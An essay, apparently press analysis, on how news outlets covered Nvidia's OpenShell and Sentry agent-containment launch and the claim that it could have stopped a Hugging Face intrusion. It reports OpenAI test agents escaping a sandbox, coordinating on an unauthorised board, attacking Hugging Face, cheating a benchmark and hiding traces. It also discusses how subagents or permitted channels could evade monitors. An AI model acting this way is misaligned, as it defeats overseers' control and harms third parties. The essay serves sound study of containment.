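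Most reports described the launch in terms of rogue agents. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026), in SiliconANGLE, presents the platform as Nvidia's response to public alarm about agents that break free of their owners. Fox Business also uses "rogue" in *Nvidia launches security platform to keep AI agents from going rogue* (Revell, 2026), and the French site LeMagIT calls the agents "déviants" in *Sûreté de l'IA* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) describes the aim more exactly, as stopping models from escaping their sandboxes.

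In its launch post, NVIDIA attributes the summer's breakouts to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than to any single new capability. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has turned against its operator, but an agent can do a lot of harm while still pursuing the task it received. The word is still accurate in one respect, because the danger comes from an agent that its operator no longer controls.

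Press reports that the platform could prevent attacks focus on the victim. *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026), published by ITPro, describes the product in its headline by referring to an attack on another company. *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026), published by Reuters, takes much the same approach. A reader responsible for a company's security could easily conclude that installing the platform would keep other people's agents out.

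The claim that the platform blocks autonomous AI attacks on corporate networks appears in none of these headlines, but it would be a natural way to summarise them. VentureBeat reported that Huang told Nvidia's conference in March that agents "in the corporate network" can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside, and that this could not be allowed. He meant agents that a company has put on its own network. Anyone who remembered that speech while reading September's news about agents hacking other organisations could mistake controls on a company's own agents for protection against other people's agents.

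### One briefing, many reports

Two Nvidia managers, Justin Boitano and Ali Golshan, briefed reporters on the platform. The Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg all included Boitano's sentence about Hugging Face in their reports, and Kobie took it from Reuters, so all four reports of the claim rest on his statement alone.

Descriptions of the partners' role varied more. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), an early version of the wire story dated 6.52 a.m. in New York, stated as fact that more than 100 companies were using the system. By 9.46, a later version, ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), attributed the figure to Nvidia and changed "companies" to "organizations". The attribution was an improvement, but the later version still described the organizations as "using" the system.

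Kitson's *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that more than 100 organisations are "currently implementing" the technology. There is no public account of such work for most of the 38 organisations named at the launch. Nellis and ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) wrote of "dozens" of partners, perhaps because they counted the named organisations instead of repeating Nvidia's total.

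The table compares eight reports. Its last column lists the sources each report relies on for claims about what the platform does. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) has the widest range of sources.

| Report | Headline claim | Threat described | Partners | Source of claims about the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, carrying the Associated Press | Stops agents "going rogue" | AI companies' models break into other organisations | More than 100 "using" it | Nvidia |
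| Nellis, Reuters | Could have stopped the Hugging Face hack, according to Nvidia | Agents hack commercial and government systems | "Dozens", including Anthropic | Nvidia |
| The Straits Times, carrying Bloomberg | Designed to stop agents "going awry" | Models escape from test environments | No number | Nvidia |
| ABC News, own report | Prevents "AI security incidents" | Agents escape from tests; AI slips out of human control | "Dozens", without OpenAI, Meta or Google | Nvidia |
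| Kobie, ITPro | Could have stopped the Hugging Face attack | Agents escape from tests and break into other systems | Several names, without OpenAI | Nvidia, partly through Reuters |
| TechSpot | Stops agents going rogue; could have prevented the hack, according to Nvidia | Agents hack other organisations or destroy data | Several names | Nvidia, Arm and IBM |
| Mascellino, Infosecurity Magazine | Secures autonomous agents | Agents bypass controls while doing assigned tasks | More than 100 "working with" it | Nvidia |
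| Kitson, TechCentral.ie | Introduces a safety platform | Models bypass test restrictions and reach outside servers | More than 100 "implementing" it | Nvidia |

The three wire services quoted nobody outside Nvidia on whether the platform works. TechSpot cited Arm and IBM, but both are partners. ABC News quoted OpenAI in its own report, but about the breach rather than the platform. Mascellino cited earlier guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned that agents can have broad access and act so fast that unexpected behaviour becomes harder to detect. That guidance supports containment in general but does not assess Nvidia's version of it. LeMagIT was the most sceptical, saying in its subheading that Nvidia would still have to prove its safeguards effective.

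On launch day, reporters would have struggled to find an outsider who had tested Sentry. But OpenShell had been public since March, so they could have asked an engineer who had used it.

Two reports add details about individual partners. TechSpot relays IBM's statement that its Agent Identity service and HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing passwords and other secrets, integrate with OpenShell to verify agents' identities and limit their access. This makes IBM an integrator, a role missing from Nvidia's lists, which gave only the company's name. Kitson reports that two large American banks, JPMorganChase and Citi, are working with Nvidia to develop open-source safety tools. Citi is not among the 38 names. If those tools become part of the platform, both banks would count as contributors, a different role from running their own agents in OpenShell.

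### Whose agent, and whose network

Nvidia sells technology for containment, which keeps a company's own agents within set limits, and for network defence, which protects its systems against intruders, including agents run by others. Some of the technology for both runs on the same chip. On a page about its security products, Nvidia presents Sentry as a way to monitor agents and quarantine those that deviate from policy. Nvidia also markets BlueField, with the memory-reading tool Argus, as a way to "detect and stop runtime attacks" on servers, and offers its Nemotron models for building agents that defend networks. Argus belongs to both groups, which makes them easy to confuse.

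Whether the platform "blocks attacks" depends on who runs the agent and who runs the platform. The example of the retailer with the delivery agent illustrates the three main possibilities.

Suppose the delivery agent can't find an order and tries to look for it in the courier's internal systems. The retailer runs the agent in OpenShell under a policy that allows only tracking queries, so OpenShell refuses the connection, provided that the policy is correct and the sandbox works. Nvidia designed the platform for this situation. The block also protects the courier, even though it hasn't installed anything.

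The same controls can protect the retailer from its own agent. TechSpot cites a coding agent that wiped a startup's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Nobody could have read an alert and intervened in that time, but a policy that denied the agent permission to delete backups would already have been in force.

Now suppose a stranger's agent attacks the retailer. It runs on the stranger's computers and contacts the retailer's online shop like any other visitor. The retailer's sandbox encloses the delivery agent, so its policies don't apply to the attacking agent. If the shop's server has an unpatched flaw, or an employee has given away a password, the attacking agent can use either one. The retailer needs ordinary network defence against this: patches, firewalls, secure logins and people who respond to alerts.

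The platform still helps a little. If the intruder hijacked the delivery agent by sending it a message with a hidden instruction, the policy would limit what the agent could do. For example, the agent couldn't open the payment records, because the policy doesn't allow it. If the retailer's servers have BlueField hardware, Argus might also spot the intruder's program in a server's memory. Argus does help defend the network, but the retailer could have bought it for that purpose even if it ran no agents.

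The result changes if the stranger runs the platform. For example, a university laboratory might be testing the attacking agent against a few of its own machines when the agent starts to explore and finds the retailer's shop. The laboratory's policy lists only its own machines, so OpenShell refuses the agent's request before it leaves the laboratory, and the retailer may never hear about it. This contains the laboratory's agent, as it did the delivery agent, and also prevents an attack on the retailer.

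This works only if the operator wants to restrain the agent. A criminal can run the agent without the platform, or run it in OpenShell under a policy that lists the retailer as a permitted destination, which OpenShell would enforce like any other policy.

### Who has to adopt it

For preventing attacks, adoption therefore matters most among those who run powerful agents, above all the AI laboratories that test new models. A company worried about being attacked cannot get this protection by installing the platform itself.

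According to Nellis, Huang has compared the problem of escaped agents with making cars safer. Like better brakes, the platform can protect other people, but they can't install it on someone else's agents, and it doesn't help against an operator who means to attack them.

Containment requires hardware and engineering time and interrupts a laboratory's tests, while much of the benefit goes to organisations the laboratory has never dealt with. Some laboratories will therefore probably do too little of it. According to the wire report carried by ABC News, Huang thinks individual companies should make sure their own models are safe for release, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want a coordinated slowdown. If adoption is voluntary, the safety of possible victims such as the retailer depends on the least careful laboratory.

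Escapes have become very damaging for the laboratories themselves. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said on 25 September that it would pause training of its most capable models, after its agents had breached an Australian government system and tried to access dozens of American government and university websites. Kobie adds that OpenAI decided not to release a model called Astra 6.1 because of concerns about its behaviour. A company in that position has strong reasons to improve its containment, whether with Nvidia's products or its own.

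It isn't yet clear which laboratories will choose Nvidia's platform. Boitano declined to comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with it, and referred reporters to the two companies. Anthropic was a partner at the launch, but its known integration covers agents that business customers run on its Claude service. A laboratory can therefore be listed as a partner without using the platform for its own tests, the use that would protect outsiders most. OpenAI, Google and Meta joined the wider reference architecture in October, but that doesn't show that they use the platform for their own tests either. SpaceXAI may be an exception, since its use of the platform with its Grok models could include testing.

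### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion that dominated the coverage began during a test of OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed in late July that the models had left a "sandboxed testing environment" and reached the open internet, according to ABC News. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an investigation. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the agents tried to hide what they had done.

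The agents were still working on their assignment. ABC News says they were trying to complete the test, while TechSpot says they were trying to cheat on a benchmark, a standardised test used to score models. No person at OpenAI directed the attack. OpenAI's report, published the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot for us and for the world".

Press accounts disagree about the date of the intrusion. Wheatley places it between May and June. The Straits Times calls it a July incident, and Morris (2026), reporting for Quartz on 27 July, wrote that it had happened only days before. The July dates probably reflect when the public learned of it.

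The direct effects seem to have been limited. TechSpot reports that the agents compromised accounts on four services, and Wheatley writes that the incident caused no known serious damage. The incident is important mainly because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human ordered. Later reports described similar behaviour by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits and attacked Hugging Face. OpenShell would have done little at Hugging Face, because the agents ran under OpenAI's control and Hugging Face's policies could not have applied to them. The platform would have had to run at OpenAI to make a large difference.

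Hugging Face has since become an Nvidia partner. It was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance in July, as Morris reported, and Nvidia named it among the companies behind the September launch. Reports differ on whether Nvidia had completed its purchase of Hugging Face by then. Nellis writes that Nvidia "paid" for it and Kobie that Nvidia had acquired it, while The Straits Times and TechSpot describe an agreement to buy it. As a partner, Hugging Face can run its own agents in OpenShell, which would protect others from them, but it would still be exposed to a swarm of agents from a laboratory that had not contained them.

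### "Could have stopped"

Boitano said the platform could have stopped the intrusion, but he qualified the claim twice. He began with "From what we know" and added the condition "if it was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on". Frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced models. He was right that the platform would have had to be in use there, so his claim does not mean that Hugging Face could have protected itself by installing it.

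Press reports often dropped the qualifications. Nellis's headline and quotation use "could", but he also paraphrases Nvidia as saying the tools "would have stopped" the hack. The Straits Times likewise attributes "would have prevented" to the company. Kobie's headline uses "could" but doesn't attribute the claim to Nvidia, although her article does. The Altoona Mirror's *Nvidia unveils AI security platform* (2026) widens the claim from one breach to "previous breaches". The online summary of Revell's report is more careful, using "could" and clearly attributing the claim to Nvidia's vice-president.

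Claiming that a lock could have stopped a burglar takes very different evidence from claiming that it would have. The first claim requires knowing only that the lock works against some burglars and that this one came through the door, while the second requires knowing how this burglar would have dealt with this lock.

Boitano's public grounds were general. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI had published detailed reports a month earlier, so Nvidia had plenty of material from which to judge, but none of the wire services mentions a test in which Nvidia recreated the intrusion. For the platform to have stopped it, four things would have had to go right:

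1. OpenAI would have had to run the test on the platform.
2. Its policy would have had to close the routes that the agents used to get out.
3. The sandbox would have had to withstand the agents' attempts to break it.
4. If the sandbox failed, Sentry would have had to notice the escape and act in time.

The timing makes the first of these hard to satisfy. If Wheatley's dates are right, OpenShell was only an early preview at the time, and Nvidia had not yet introduced Sentry. OpenAI could have tried the preview but could not have bought the platform that Nvidia launched in September. Boitano's claim is best read as a statement about future tests like this one.

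Nvidia's design helps more with the policy. OpenShell denies access by default, so a route that an engineer forgot about would normally have stayed closed. That is a better starting point than an environment where somebody has to think of every route and close it. But the policy would still have had to let the agents do the work the test required, and each permission is a possible way out.

According to Nellis, Golshan told reporters that Nvidia's tools use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as an agent starting several subagents to get past a block on itself. But agents that were started separately can also cooperate, and OpenShell's cap on subagents' permissions doesn't restrict messages between them. OpenShell's policy would have blocked the swarm from the message board if reaching it required a forbidden connection. If the agents had instead set up the board on a service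 that the test allowed them to use, each message could have looked like permitted traffic.

Nobody outside OpenAI and its investigators can say much about whether OpenShell would have contained these agents. The agents had already escaped from one sandbox, so Nvidia's case depends on OpenShell being a stronger one. That is plausible, but comparing it with OpenAI's environment would require technical details of both.

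Sentry is the most persuasive part of the claim. The attack involved hundreds of agents and tens of thousands of messages, so a monitor on the path to the model would have had many chances to notice unusual activity. The agents' attempts to hide their activity would also have been less effective, because Sentry keeps its record on a processor they can't reach. Even if Sentry had missed the start of the attack, it might have limited how many agents took part.

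So Boitano's "could have" is defensible if it assumes that OpenAI had used the full platform with a careful policy, but the evidence doesn't support "would have". The claim also doesn't support the idea that a company can buy the platform to keep such swarms out.

### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, no published independent test shows how well OpenShell or Sentry contains a capable agent, so Wheatley's description of OpenShell as "watertight" is not backed by one. Red Hat's trial with a Claude agent and CoreWeave's speed measurements come closest, but neither measured this, and both companies are partners.

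Nvidia made a more modest claim in its December announcement than appeared in September's headlines. It said its infrastructure and software give organisations greater control and stronger governance over how agents operate, which describes containment.

An earlier flaw in another Nvidia product shows why outside testing is useful. Kerravala recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical weakness in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in containers use Nvidia's chips. The weakness, which Wiz called NVIDIAScape, allowed a program to escape from its container. Outsiders found it after Nvidia had released the toolkit and many companies were relying on it. The flaw is not evidence that OpenShell, which is different software, has the same weakness. Kerravala notes that when nearly every AI workload depends on one company's code, such a flaw becomes a risk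 to the whole industry. The same would be true of OpenShell if it became the standard sandbox, since an agent that learned to escape from one copy could escape from many.

Sentry exists partly to limit the damage from such a flaw, so a test should measure the two components separately. Testers could give a capable agent a task that it can complete only by leaving its sandbox, run it many times, and count the escapes from OpenShell alone. They could then give the agent control of the host machine, as if OpenShell had already failed, and measure how long Sentry takes to detect it. Nvidia's figure of milliseconds doesn't include detection time. Comparing the results with those from an ordinary container would help customers see how much safety the platform adds to what they already have.

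The testers would also have to run harmless agents on normal work, because a monitor that quarantined every agent would catch every escape but be unusable. The retailer might switch Sentry off if it stopped too many delivery agents by mistake each week.

Recreating the Hugging Face intrusion would be the most direct check on Boitano's claim. It would need many agents running at once and able to communicate, inside a closed network with a copy of the target. Irregular and Armadin have relevant skills, but both are Nvidia's partners. METR and Redwood Research already know the incident in detail, and neither was named as a partner at the launch.
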